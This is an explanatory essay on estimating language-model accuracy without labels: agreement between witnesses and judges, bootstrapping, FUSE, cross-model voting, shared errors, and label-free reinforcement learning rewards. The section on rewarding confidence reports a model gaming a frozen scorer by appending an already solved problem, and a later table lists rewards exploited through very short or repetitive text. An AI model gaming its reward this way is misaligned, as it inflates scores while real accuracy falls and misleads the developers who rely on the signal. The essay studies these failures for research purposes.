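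Now suppose that every crime scene contains a misleading clue that points to one innocent suspect. Each of two witnesses independently names that suspect with probability 0.55 and each of the nine others, including the culprit, with probability 0.05. If the witnesses agree, the person they name is guilty with probability 0.05²/0.325, or about 0.008.

| How the witnesses testify | How often they agree | Probability of guilt when they agree |
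|---|---|---|
| Independently, each with a 0.55 chance of naming the culprit | 32.5% | 0.93 |
| The second copies the first | 100% | 0.55 |
| Both guess at random | 10% | 0.10 |
| Separately, but misled by the same clue | 32.5% | 0.008 |

A detective who followed many cases without learning who was guilty could still use how often witnesses agreed to identify those who copied others or guessed. But the detective could not tell reliable witnesses from those misled by a shared clue if that clue was equally likely to point to any suspect. The eight samples are ambiguous in the same way, since the model may favor 42 because it is right or because something in the question is misleading.

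Lewis recognized that agreement is worthless if the witnesses "got together and fudged their stories" (quoted in Olsson 2002, *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*). He also required each report to have at least a little credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour rejected this requirement in 1985, arguing that agreement between independent witnesses could create credibility from nothing.

Michael Huemer and Olsson proved Lewis right under conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether a suspect is guilty, one report gives no further information about the other. If a report alone doesn't change the probability of guilt, the witness must be equally likely to make it whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. The chance of two such reports is the product of their separate chances, so it is also the same either way, and

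P(guilty | both reports) = P(guilty).

A hundred random guessers who all named the same suspect would therefore leave the probability at 0.10. But even slightly informative witnesses can add up to strong evidence. If each witness names the culprit with probability 0.19 and each innocent suspect with probability 0.09, one report raises the probability that the named suspect is guilty to 0.19, two that agree raise it to 0.33, and ten raise it to 0.995.

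Huemer later rejected this use of conditional independence and returned to the earlier argument in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* A variation on the ten-suspect example shows that, without conditional independence, agreement can be evidence of guilt even when each report alone is worthless. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that both witnesses are honest and name the culprit. Otherwise, both protect the culprit, and each independently names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. The person named in a single report is guilty with probability 0.10, the same as a suspect picked at random. But the witnesses both name the culprit with probability 0.1, and both name the same innocent person with probability 0.9 × 1/9, which is also 0.1. If they agree, the person they name is therefore guilty with probability 0.50.

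Here agreement does create credibility, because it is evidence that the witnesses are honest. This depends on the dishonest witnesses choosing at random. If they had all planned together to frame the same innocent person, their agreement would leave the probability at 0.10.

Olsson also criticizes Lewis for suggesting that we need to know only that the witnesses have some credibility, not how much. In the examples above, two agreeing witnesses justify a probability of 0.33 or 0.93 depending on how reliable they are, so agreement alone can't determine the figure. Likewise, the probability that a language model's 6–2 majority answer is right varies with the model and the kind of question.

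Agreement alone cannot always show which of two stories is more probable. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann say that coherence, or how well a set of claims fits together, boosts our confidence when the sources are independent and partly reliable and everything else is equal. But they also found pairs of three-claim stories where one story is more probable if the sources are less reliable and the other is more probable if the sources are more reliable. A measure computed only from the probabilities of the claims must rank the two stories the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Olsson later proved a similar result for two witnesses who make the same claim.

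These results rule out a coherence measure that always works, but one that usually works may still exist. Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports simulations by Staffan Angere in which greater coherence went with higher probability in most cases for almost all established measures. Similarly, greater agreement between a model's samples usually goes with a higher probability of correctness.

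### A source that vouches for itself

If agreement has to be combined with a measure of reliability, getting that measure from the source itself creates a problem that Jonathan Vogel described in 2000. A driver called Roxanne sees that her fuel gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then compares the reading with that conclusion and counts the gauge as right. After ten days of this, the gauge has a perfect record, and she concludes that it is reliable. But she has never checked the tank in any other way, and a gauge stuck on "full" would have earned the same record.

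Philosophers call this bootstrapping. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* explains that it is a problem for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process and the believer has no reason to doubt it. If Roxanne's gauge and eyesight are in fact reliable, each of her daily beliefs is justified, and reliabilism seems to let her combine them into a justified belief that the gauge is reliable. In *Bootstrapping*, Cohen argues that the problem also affects any other theory on which a source can justify beliefs before we have a reason to think the source is reliable. Some philosophers avoid the problem by holding that we have a reason to trust perception before any experience. It is hard to see an equivalent reason to trust a language model, because its reliability varies so much from one kind of question to another.

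If a model's own answers serve as the labels for grading them, the measured accuracy is 100%, no matter how many answers are wrong. Wang calls this pseudo-label circularity, and it is the same kind of bootstrapping as Roxanne's.

Drawing a new sample is a better test because the model can give a different answer the second time. If it answers 42 and then 36, at least one of the answers is wrong, whereas Roxanne's procedure could never have produced evidence against the gauge. But if the second answer is also 42, we learn only that the model is consistent.

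## Can other models take the place of an answer key?

A second model may make different mistakes from the first, so agreement between them can be stronger evidence that an answer is correct than the same model repeating it. The second model can act as a judge, or verifier, which reads and scores an answer, or as another solver, which works on the question without seeing the first answer. Using it in either role requires knowing how reliable it is. With three or more judges, the verdicts alone are enough to estimate each judge's accuracy, provided that their errors are conditionally independent, meaning independent given whether the answer is actually correct.

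### Scoring three judges by how often they agree

Suppose three judges mark the same large set of answers as right (+1) or wrong (−1), and half of the answers are right. A judge's balanced accuracy, π, is the average of the share of right answers it passes and the share of wrong answers it rejects. The judges' balanced accuracies are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and each judge is as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones. We don't know these accuracies, but we can count how often each pair of judges agrees. The first and second agree on 62% of the answers, the first and third on 74%, and the second and third on 66%.

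The covariance of two verdicts measures how strongly they move together. In this balanced case it is twice the agreement rate minus 1, which gives C₁₂ = 0.24, C₁₃ = 0.48 and C₂₃ = 0.32. Because the errors are independent, the verdicts move together only through the truth, and

C₁₂ = (2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1),

with matching equations for the other two pairs. Three equations with three unknowns have a simple solution:

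(2π₁ − 1)² = C₁₂ · C₁₃ / C₂₃ = 0.24 · 0.48 / 0.32 = 0.36.

So 2π₁ − 1 is either 0.6 or −0.6, and the first judge's balanced accuracy is either 0.8 or 0.2. The same calculation gives 0.7 or 0.3 for the second judge and 0.9 or 0.1 for the third. All the covariances are positive, so the three judges are either all better than chance or all worse.

More data can't settle which judges are better than chance and which are worse, because the covariances between their verdicts would be the same if we swapped the right and wrong answers and left every verdict alone. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) deals with this by assuming that one designated judge is better than chance. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) assumes that more than half of the judges are, without specifying which ones.

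If right and wrong answers aren't equally common, each covariance is multiplied by 1 − b², where b is the share of answers that are right minus the share that are wrong. When 90% of the answers are right, this factor is 0.36, and assuming an even split would give estimates of 0.68, 0.62 and 0.74 for the three accuracies. The third-order covariance, which is the average product of all three verdicts' deviations from their means, provides the extra equation needed to solve for b. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the factor is 0 and the verdicts contain no information about accuracy.

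### Why one or two judges are not enough

If a single judge passes half of the answers, it might be perfect and half of the answers right, or it might be passing answers at random. A second judge adds only one covariance, which isn't enough to determine two accuracies. Hanada and Futami give a family of examples in which half of the answers are right and two judges have a covariance of 0.24. The accuracies could be 0.8 and 0.7, as above, or 0.65 and 0.9, or any other pair for which the two values of 2π − 1 multiply to 0.24. The share of answers that both judges pass, the share that both reject and the share on which they disagree would be the same for all these pairs.

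Two judges can be enough if the answers fall into two groups with different shares of right answers, such as those given with low and high confidence. Suppose 30% of the answers are right in the first group and 80% in the second. A judge with an accuracy of 0.8 then passes 38% of the first group and 68% of the second, while a judge with an accuracy of 0.7 passes 42% and 62%. The ratio of the two increases, 30 to 20, equals the ratio of the judges' values of 2π − 1, and the covariances within each group determine the rest. Hanada and Futami prove that this works without knowing the shares in advance. But each judge must have the same error rates in both groups, which is doubtful if the low-confidence group contains the harder questions.

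When these assumptions hold, the estimates are accurate enough to be useful. On census income data, Hanada and Futami simulated two to four annotators whose errors met the assumptions, and used their labels to recalibrate existing predictors. Treating the average vote as the truth raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.066 to 0.092, but correcting the votes for the annotators' estimated error rates lowered it to 0.008.

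### How shared errors distort the scores

Now suppose the first two judges keep the same individual accuracies but are both wrong on 8.5% of the answers, instead of the 6% expected from independent errors. Their agreement rises from 62% to 67%, and C₁₂ from 0.24 to 0.34.

| Judge | True balanced accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with C₁₂ = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
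| Second | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The first judge now appears better than the third. The formula counts all agreement as a sign of accuracy, so it raises the accuracy estimates for the two judges that share mistakes and lowers the estimate for the one that doesn't.

The distorted estimates can reverse a decision. Suppose the first two judges pass an answer and the third rejects it. The estimates give odds of (0.857/0.143) · (0.738/0.262) · (0.164/0.836), or about 3.3 to 1, that the answer is right, a probability of 0.77. The first two judges jointly pass 58.5% of right answers and 8.5% of wrong ones, and the third rejects 10% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. The true odds are therefore (0.585 · 0.1)/(0.085 · 0.9), or 0.76 to 1, a probability of 0.43.

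A tendency that all the judges share is harder to detect. Suppose they judge whether an answer is clearly written instead of whether it is correct, and clarity coincides with correctness for 70% of the answers. If they recognize clear writing with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, their verdicts have the same covariances as in the original example, but their accuracies at recognizing correct answers are only 0.62, 0.58 and 0.66. The method finds a hidden property that explains the verdicts, but we can't tell from the verdicts alone whether that property is correctness. The example of the two worlds showed the same problem with a single model.

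### FUSE, step by step

Lee and colleagues designed FUSE to choose among many responses to a question when several imperfect verifiers have scored each one. The original method for estimating accuracies from covariances weights the verifiers as if all their errors were independent. It chose worse answers than a plain average of their scores in 7 of 10 tests, so FUSE relaxes the independence assumption.

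1. Each verifier's scores become +1 or −1 according to a threshold. FUSE searches for the set of thresholds that makes the verdicts look as independent as possible.
2. The covariances and third-order covariances give an estimate of how often each verifier passes right answers and rejects wrong ones, and of the share of responses that are right. By default, FUSE drops verifiers that appear worse than chance.
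3. For every group of three verifiers, FUSE calculates the probability that a response is right, as in the example with two passes and one rejection. It then averages these probabilities over all the groups.
4. The averages serve as stand-ins for labels. FUSE fits a logistic regression, a weighted sum of the original scores converted to a probability, to match them as well as possible.
5. The response with the highest fitted probability is the one returned.

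The first step needs a measure of dependence that doesn't use labels. If the errors within every group of three verifiers are independent, then dividing a group's third-order covariance by the covariance of its first two members leaves

T₁₂₃ / C₁₂ = −2b(2π₃ − 1).

The right-hand side depends on the third verifier but not the other two. FUSE therefore holds the third verifier fixed, computes this ratio for different pairs of the others, and measures how much the ratio varies. If it varies by more than sampling noise can explain, the errors can't be independent.

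A small variation in the ratio doesn't show that the judges' errors are independent. With only three judges there is a single pair to compute, so the ratio can't vary. The check also fails completely in the example above. When half of the answers are right and the judges err in the same way on right and wrong answers, every third-order covariance is zero, however strongly the errors are correlated. Judges who all respond to clear writing would therefore pass, no matter how many there are. Choosing thresholds that minimize the variation may remove some of the dependence or only hide it.

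Lee and colleagues compared FUSE with a plain average and with two methods trained on labels for 5% of the questions, Weaver (an earlier method for combining verifiers) and logistic regression. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. The first ten rows use 100 responses per question and up to 33 verifiers. The last two use 50 responses per question, with seven verifiers for Humanity's Last Exam and nine for the olympiad problems.

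| Model answering | Benchmark | One response | Average score | FUSE | Weaver (5% labels) | Logistic regression (5% labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPQA | 42.9 | 60.1 | 66.8 | 66.4 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPQA Diamond | 42.3 | 57.6 | 64.4 | 64.1 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH-500 | 78.0 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 93.4 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 82.6 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 94.9 | 93.1 |
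| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU-Pro | 69.9 | 87.0 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPQA | 28.3 | 37.8 | 40.5 | 47.1 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPQA Diamond | 28.3 | 38.4 | 42.7 | 46.5 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 49.9 | 75.2 | 83.9 | 74.8 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 64.1 | 81.9 | 84.9 | 85.7 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 46.6 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 67.2 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam (649 questions) | 52.1 | 51.4 | 54.3 | 51.2 | 53.4 |
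| Qwen3-30B | Olympiad shortlist (123 problems) | 53.3 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 62.1 | 60.2 |

FUSE beat the plain average in all ten Llama settings, by a mean of 4.1 points, and roughly matched Weaver without using any labels. Weaver did better on three of the five 8B benchmarks, and logistic regression did better on MATH-500 with both Llama models, so even a few labels can help more than a sophisticated label-free method. However, the labels have to come from similar questions. On a mixture of five benchmarks with labels only from GPQA, Weaver reached 58.4% for the 8B model, compared with 64.2% for the plain average and 65.2% for FUSE.

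On the olympiad problems, FUSE only tied with the plain average. The nine verifiers were about equally accurate and their errors were nearly independent, so weighting them unequally could help little. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain over taking one response was 2.2 points, or about 14 questions. The researchers had excluded every question that Gemini never answered correctly.

That exclusion matters because the better-than-chance assumption has to hold for each question when FUSE scores questions separately. Suppose all three judges in our eight-sample example find 42 convincing, so they pass the six traces that answer 42 and reject the two that answer 36. Because they agree on every trace, they look like perfect judges, and FUSE returns 42. The assumption rules out the other explanation, that all three are wrong about every trace.

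Lee and colleagues point out that averaging repeated scores from the same verifier removes only the randomness in its scoring and leaves its balanced accuracy unchanged. Better evidence has to come from verifiers that make different errors, which makes the method cumbersome to run, as the researchers acknowledge.

### A vote across models

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) used other models as solvers instead of judges. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 then each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates or one another's work. Each candidate's score was the number of these three models that reached the same answer, with ties broken by how often that answer appeared among the 12 candidates.

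The table compares this with self-consistency over the 12 candidates and with asking Qwen3-235B to rate each of its own candidates from 0 to 10. The best possible result comes from picking a correct candidate whenever there is one. The last column is from a separate test in which all four models, including Qwen, answered directly. All figures except the number of problems are percentages.

| Benchmark | Problems | Self-consistency | Own ratings | Cross-model vote | Best possible | All four models give the same wrong answer |
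|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 | 0.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 | 4.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 | 3.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 | 14.3 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.9 | 1.4 |

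The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to six problems, and the gain on AIME 2025 to two. The AIME 2025 gain is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the same panel at 33.3%, which would be no gain. The 7.2-point gain on OlympiadBench is better evidence because that benchmark has 674 problems. The vote also matched or beat four trained verifiers on the four benchmarks where Liu compared them. On MATH-500 it scored 96.6%, while the verifiers scored 92.8% to 95.6%, and its one-point lead over the best verifier could be chance.

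Liu attributes the gains to models making different mistakes. The average error correlation was 0.68 between two samples from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family, and 0.47 between models from different families. But the gains may also arise because the other models are better than Qwen at these problems. Liu also compared panels of distinct models with repeated samples from the same models, holding average accuracy equal. The clearest evidence that variety itself matters comes from the 30 problems in AIME 2024, where the distinct models gained 12.5 to 16.7 points over repeated samples. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

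The science and knowledge results also call for caution because Liu's prompt or grader may have caused many acceptable answers to be marked wrong. Self-consistency with Qwen3-235B reached only 33.3% on GPQA Diamond and 43.8% on MMLU-Pro. In Lee and colleagues' data, single responses from Llama 3.3 70B, an older and generally weaker model, were right 42.3% and 69.9% of the time.

When all four models agreed on an answer in mathematics, it was almost always right. On MATH-500 they all agreed on 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On the two AIME sets, all 16 unanimous answers were right, though with a true error rate of 17% that would still happen about one time in 20. Unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro.

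The same idea works for programs. Because programs rarely match word for word, Liu counted two as agreeing if they gave identical outputs on the same inputs. On 164 coding problems, programs passed held-out tests 95.2% of the time when all four models agreed and 52.9% of the time when they didn't.

### A formula for unanimous error

An agreement signal can't flag an answer that is wrong and unanimous. Liu derives how often this should happen from three numbers: the models' average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between their errors, and the shared-error rate s, which is the probability that a model that errs gives the one wrong answer that attracts the others. Each question has its own difficulty, drawn from a Beta distribution, and this makes the models tend to fail on the same questions. With k = 1/ρ − 1, the probability that all M models give the same wrong answer is

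s^M · ∏ⱼ₌₀^(M−1) [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j).

For four models with an accuracy of 0.6, an error correlation of 0.3 and a shared-error rate of 0.5, k is 2.33 and the four fractions are 0.40, 0.58, 0.68 and 0.74. The first fraction is the chance that one model errs, the second is the chance that another errs given that the first did, and so on. Their product, 0.116, is the probability that all four are wrong, and multiplying it by 0.5⁴ gives 0.7%. If the errors were independent, every fraction would be 0.40 and the result would be 0.16%.

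The corresponding chance that all four are right is 28%, so a unanimous answer would be right about 97.5% of the time. That figure depends heavily on the shared-error rate s, which the formula raises to the fourth power. If s were 0.9 instead of 0.5, all four models would give the same wrong answer to 7.6% of questions, and more than a fifth of the unanimous answers would be wrong.

Assuming a single common wrong answer is too simple for multiple-choice questions, where several wrong answers can be common. On MMLU-Pro, the formula predicted unanimous error on 41% of questions, but the observed rate was 14%. Liu then allowed for up to six common wrong answers, which lowered the prediction to 15.5%. Across all seven benchmarks, the revised predictions of unanimous error were off by an average of 0.9 percentage points. Predictions of the vote's accuracy were off by 2.8 points on average, but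 were 10 points too high on AIME 2025.

Liu calls the formula parameter-free because nothing in it is fitted to the results it predicts. Although the vote itself needs no labels, the formula does, because accuracy, error correlation and the shared-error rate all have to be measured on questions with known answers.

### Evidence that models share their errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. They used published multiple-choice results for 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On HELM, pairs of models agreed on average 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

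Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture, so they are not necessarily better at checking one another.

Random picking is a weak baseline, because question writers design some wrong options to be tempting. Ding used a stricter baseline in a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. It shuffled each model's wrong answers across questions while keeping the model's tendency to favor certain option letters.

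| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected from letter preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Repeated samples from each model also tended to agree on these shared wrong answers, so self-consistency would not have flagged them. On six of the 46 questions, all four models were wrong. The answer key may be wrong on some of these, including one where every model chose D and the key has B.

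Shared errors distort evaluations that use one model's answers as the key. Suppose the model supplying the key is right on 80% of questions, and a weaker model is right on 60%, all of them among that 80%. Both are wrong on the other 20%, and if they agree on 60% of those, the weaker model gains 12 points and its measured accuracy is 72%. Now suppose a stronger model is right on 90%, including everything the first model gets right. It loses 10 points on the questions only it gets right and, at the same rate of agreement, gains 6 from shared errors, so it scores 86%. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that using a model's answers as the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the model supplying the key, and understated that of stronger ones.

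In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) studied a task that depends more on judgment. Three models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, read 100 excerpts from online mathematics tutoring and classified the cause of the student's error. The options included a conceptual gap, a slip in carrying out a correct method, and too little information to tell. Two people classified the same excerpts and resolved their disagreements without seeing the models' labels.

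The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Pairs of models had a κ of 0.755 to 0.781, but each model's κ with the human consensus was only 0.524 to 0.597. The majority label of the three models had a κ of 0.568 with the human consensus, no better than the best single model. The models shared a bias toward labeling excerpts as conceptual gaps. They gave that label to 61% of the cases that people had classed as procedural slips, though there were only six such cases. They also labeled 9% to 10% of excerpts as having too little information, compared with 21% for people.

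These numbers show what could happen if we scored the models by their agreement with each other. For a balanced yes-or-no question, κ is the same as the covariance used earlier. This task has six labels, so the analogy is rough, but if we put the three κ values between models into the three-judge formula as covariances, we get an estimated κ with the truth of 0.86 to 0.89. GPT-5.6 Terra, which agreed least with the people, gets the highest estimate, though the differences between the models are within the margin of error.

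The human consensus is less certain than a usual answer key, however. Before discussing their disagreements, the two people had a κ of only 0.588 with each other, about the same as the models had with the final consensus. The models also worked from the same instructions and the same 17 examples, which may have increased their agreement. The study shows that models can agree with each other much more than they agree with people, but it is weaker evidence about who was right.

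### Why the findings seem to conflict

Liu found that all four models rarely gave the same wrong answer, whereas Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong on Helm, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The results differ partly because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Liu counted unanimous errors among four models as a share of all questions. A 60% agreement rate means s² = 0.6 in Liu's simple formula. With the same accuracy and error correlation as before, four models would then be unanimously wrong on 4.2% of questions, close to the 4.0% that Liu observed on OlympiadBench. That is still enough to make 13% of unanimous answers wrong.

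The form of the answer probably explains more. Kim and colleagues' questions and Ding's were all multiple-choice, so a model that erred had only a few wrong answers to choose from, some of them written to attract mistakes. An AIME answer can be any integer from 0 to 999, and unrelated mistakes seldom produce the same one. Liu's results fit this, since unanimous errors were by far most common on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. But subject and format change together in these comparisons. Giving the same models the same questions with and without the options would separate their effects.

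The problem remains with open-ended answers if models share a convention. Liu examined the six GPQA questions on which all four models gave the same answer and the grader marked it wrong. Two of the answers were correct but in an unexpected format. On a third question, the models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key expressed it per gram. On a fourth, all four made the same assumption when counting a particle's revolutions in an accelerator and got 2,500 instead of 3,536. The bias toward conceptual gaps in the tutoring study may be a similar shared habit, on a task with no calculation to correct it.

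Voting also tolerates correlated errors much better than scoring judges without labels does. A vote can succeed even when errors are strongly correlated, as long as the right answer remains more common than any single wrong one. Liu's models had an error correlation of 0.47, and voting still improved accuracy. In the three-judge example, a modest excess of shared mistakes was enough to rank the wrong judge first. A panel can therefore be good at choosing answers even when its agreement is a poor measure of its accuracy.

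Measuring that accuracy takes some labels, though perhaps not many. Liu estimated the uncertainty in the formula's predictions by repeatedly resampling the labeled problems. The 90% interval for the vote's accuracy was 94.4% to 97.1% with 500 MATH problems, and 67% to 84% with the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Liu could take the pattern of shared wrong answers from other benchmarks without losing precision, but needed labeled problems of the same kind to measure the models' accuracy and error correlation.

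## What happens when the estimate is used as a training reward?

Besides scoring traces that a model has already written, developers can use a signal as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the model learns to write traces that score higher. Using it as a reward tests the signal much more severely. A signal can rank existing traces well because high scores usually accompany correct answers, but training favors any change that raises the score, whether or not it improves accuracy. For example, shorter traces are more often correct, but a model rewarded for brevity could learn to skip the reasoning.

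### Rewarding the majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*, turns the self-consistency vote into a reward. The model answers a question many times, and trace i with answer aᵢ gets

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ is the most common answer, and 0 otherwise.

The GRPO algorithm then compares each trace with the others for the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

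Training makes traces with a positive Aᵢ more probable and traces with a negative Aᵢ less probable. In the eight-sample example, the six traces that answer 42 each get +0.58 and the two that answer 36 each get −1.73, so training makes the correct answer, 36, less probable.

Zuo and colleagues trained models on each benchmark's questions without using the labels. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA Diamond. On AMC problems, a smaller model's single-sample accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training, so training must have done more than teach the model to repeat its original majority answers.

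The researchers partly credit what they call "lucky hits". When training on AIME began, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were right. The wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match the majority answer and rightly got 0. I think the 92% overstates how good the reward is. When the majority answer is wrong, every trace that gets a 1 is wrong, so training still promotes a wrong answer. In the eight-sample example, all eight rewards are wrong.

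### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use confidence instead. Their method, Intuitor, rewards a trace of N tokens with the self-certainty score described earlier,

u = (1/N) Σᵢ KL(uniform ‖ Pᵢ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and Pᵢ is the token distribution at position i. GRPO then uses u in place of r.

Training Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor on 7,500 MATH problems raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for training with either true labels or majority votes. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with true labels on the same math problems lowered it to 8.5%.

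In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model compute the self-certainty scores, and the model in training learned to exploit them. After about 100 updates, it had learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The frozen copy gave this extra text very high scores, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the model being trained computed the scores itself, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents such exploitation. Later experiments with longer training suggest that updating the scorer only delays the decline.

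### Sharpening

These methods usually include a penalty for moving away from the original model. With penalty strength β, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model π₀. The best possible model is then

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

The majority reward multiplies the probability of every trace that gives the majority answer by e^(1/β) and leaves the others unchanged, before all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan derive this result in *Certified Self-Consistency* and describe it as an exponential tilt toward the model's most probable answer.

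Suppose the model answers 42 with probability 0.75 and 36 with probability 0.25, and e^(1/β) = 3. The odds for 42 triple from 3:1 to 9:1, so the probabilities become 0.90 and 0.10. Here, this is equivalent to squaring both probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. The probabilities change in the same way whichever answer is correct.

Sharpening also reduces the number of samples needed to certify the model's most probable answer. By the approximate formula given earlier, certifying 42 at ε = 0.05 takes about 24 samples before this tilt and 9 after it. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan present this reduction as a benefit, which it is unless 42 is wrong. In that case, the system will return a wrong answer sooner and with the same statistical guarantee.

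In practice, the penalty may do little to limit sharpening. Zhao and colleagues set β to 0.005 by default, which would make the factor e^(1/β) equal to e^200 if the reward were 0 or 1.

### Early gains and later collapse

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five label-free rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without reasoning training, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. In the table, yᵢ is the token at position i and Hᵢ is the entropy at that position.

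| Reward | Formula for one trace | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer is the most common, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Average divergence of Pᵢ from uniform, as in Intuitor | Gradual decline |
| Sequence probability | Product of Pᵢ(yᵢ) | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | Average of log Pᵢ(yᵢ) | Repetitive text |
| Negative entropy | Average of −Hᵢ | Repetitive text |

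The last three failures follow from the formulas. A model can raise a product of probabilities by writing less, and it can raise an average probability by padding the trace with predictable text.

Early in training, the majority reward matched or beat true labels on all three tests. Later, the majority reward kept rising while test accuracy and the share of correct rewards fell. Nearly every tested setting of temperature, batch size, penalty strength and number of samples eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable combination tested collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

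He and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem: if the majority answer to a question never changes and every update makes it more probable, its probability converges to 1. These assumptions don't guarantee convergence to 1, because the probability could rise in ever smaller steps and level off below 1. The theorem also doesn't explain the collapse. If the majority answers never changed, accuracy on the training problems would approach that of the original vote, which is usually higher than that of a single sample. But in one run with an older Qwen base model, the share of correct rewards fell to nearly zero within 200 steps. For that to happen, the model's samples must have agreed on wrong answers to almost every problem, including ones where the original majority was right. So sharpening can explain the early gain, but the collapse must also involve changes that spread from one problem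 to another.

### Training on one problem at a time

To isolate sharpening from these effects, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong. The outcome depended mostly on whether the highest-scoring trace was usually correct.

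They then trained, again one at a time, on six other problems where the highest-scoring trace was usually wrong. The model's answers to two problems outside the training set still went from wrong to right. But these were the same two that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so the researchers already knew greater confidence would help there. The result shows that sharpening can transfer between problems, but not how often the transfer helps.

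### Predicting and delaying collapse

Training remained stable for 600 steps with 128 or fewer training problems but collapsed with 512 or more. He et al. suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems without changing its general behavior. This may be why TTRL works on small benchmarks such as AIME.

Training on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong still improved accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers for these problems was correct. The reward was by then going only to wrong answers, so it couldn't have been identifying correct ones.

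He and colleagues propose the "Model Collapse Step", the point at which fewer than 1% of the majority rewards are correct, to predict which models will benefit from reinforcement learning with true labels. Across seven models, a later collapse went with a larger gain from labeled training, and measuring the step took less than a fifth of the tokens that labeled training did. By the researchers' definition, checking whether a reward is correct means comparing it with the true answer, so the measure needs labels, although they say it does not. A developer without labels would see only the reward rising, which happens both before and during the collapse.

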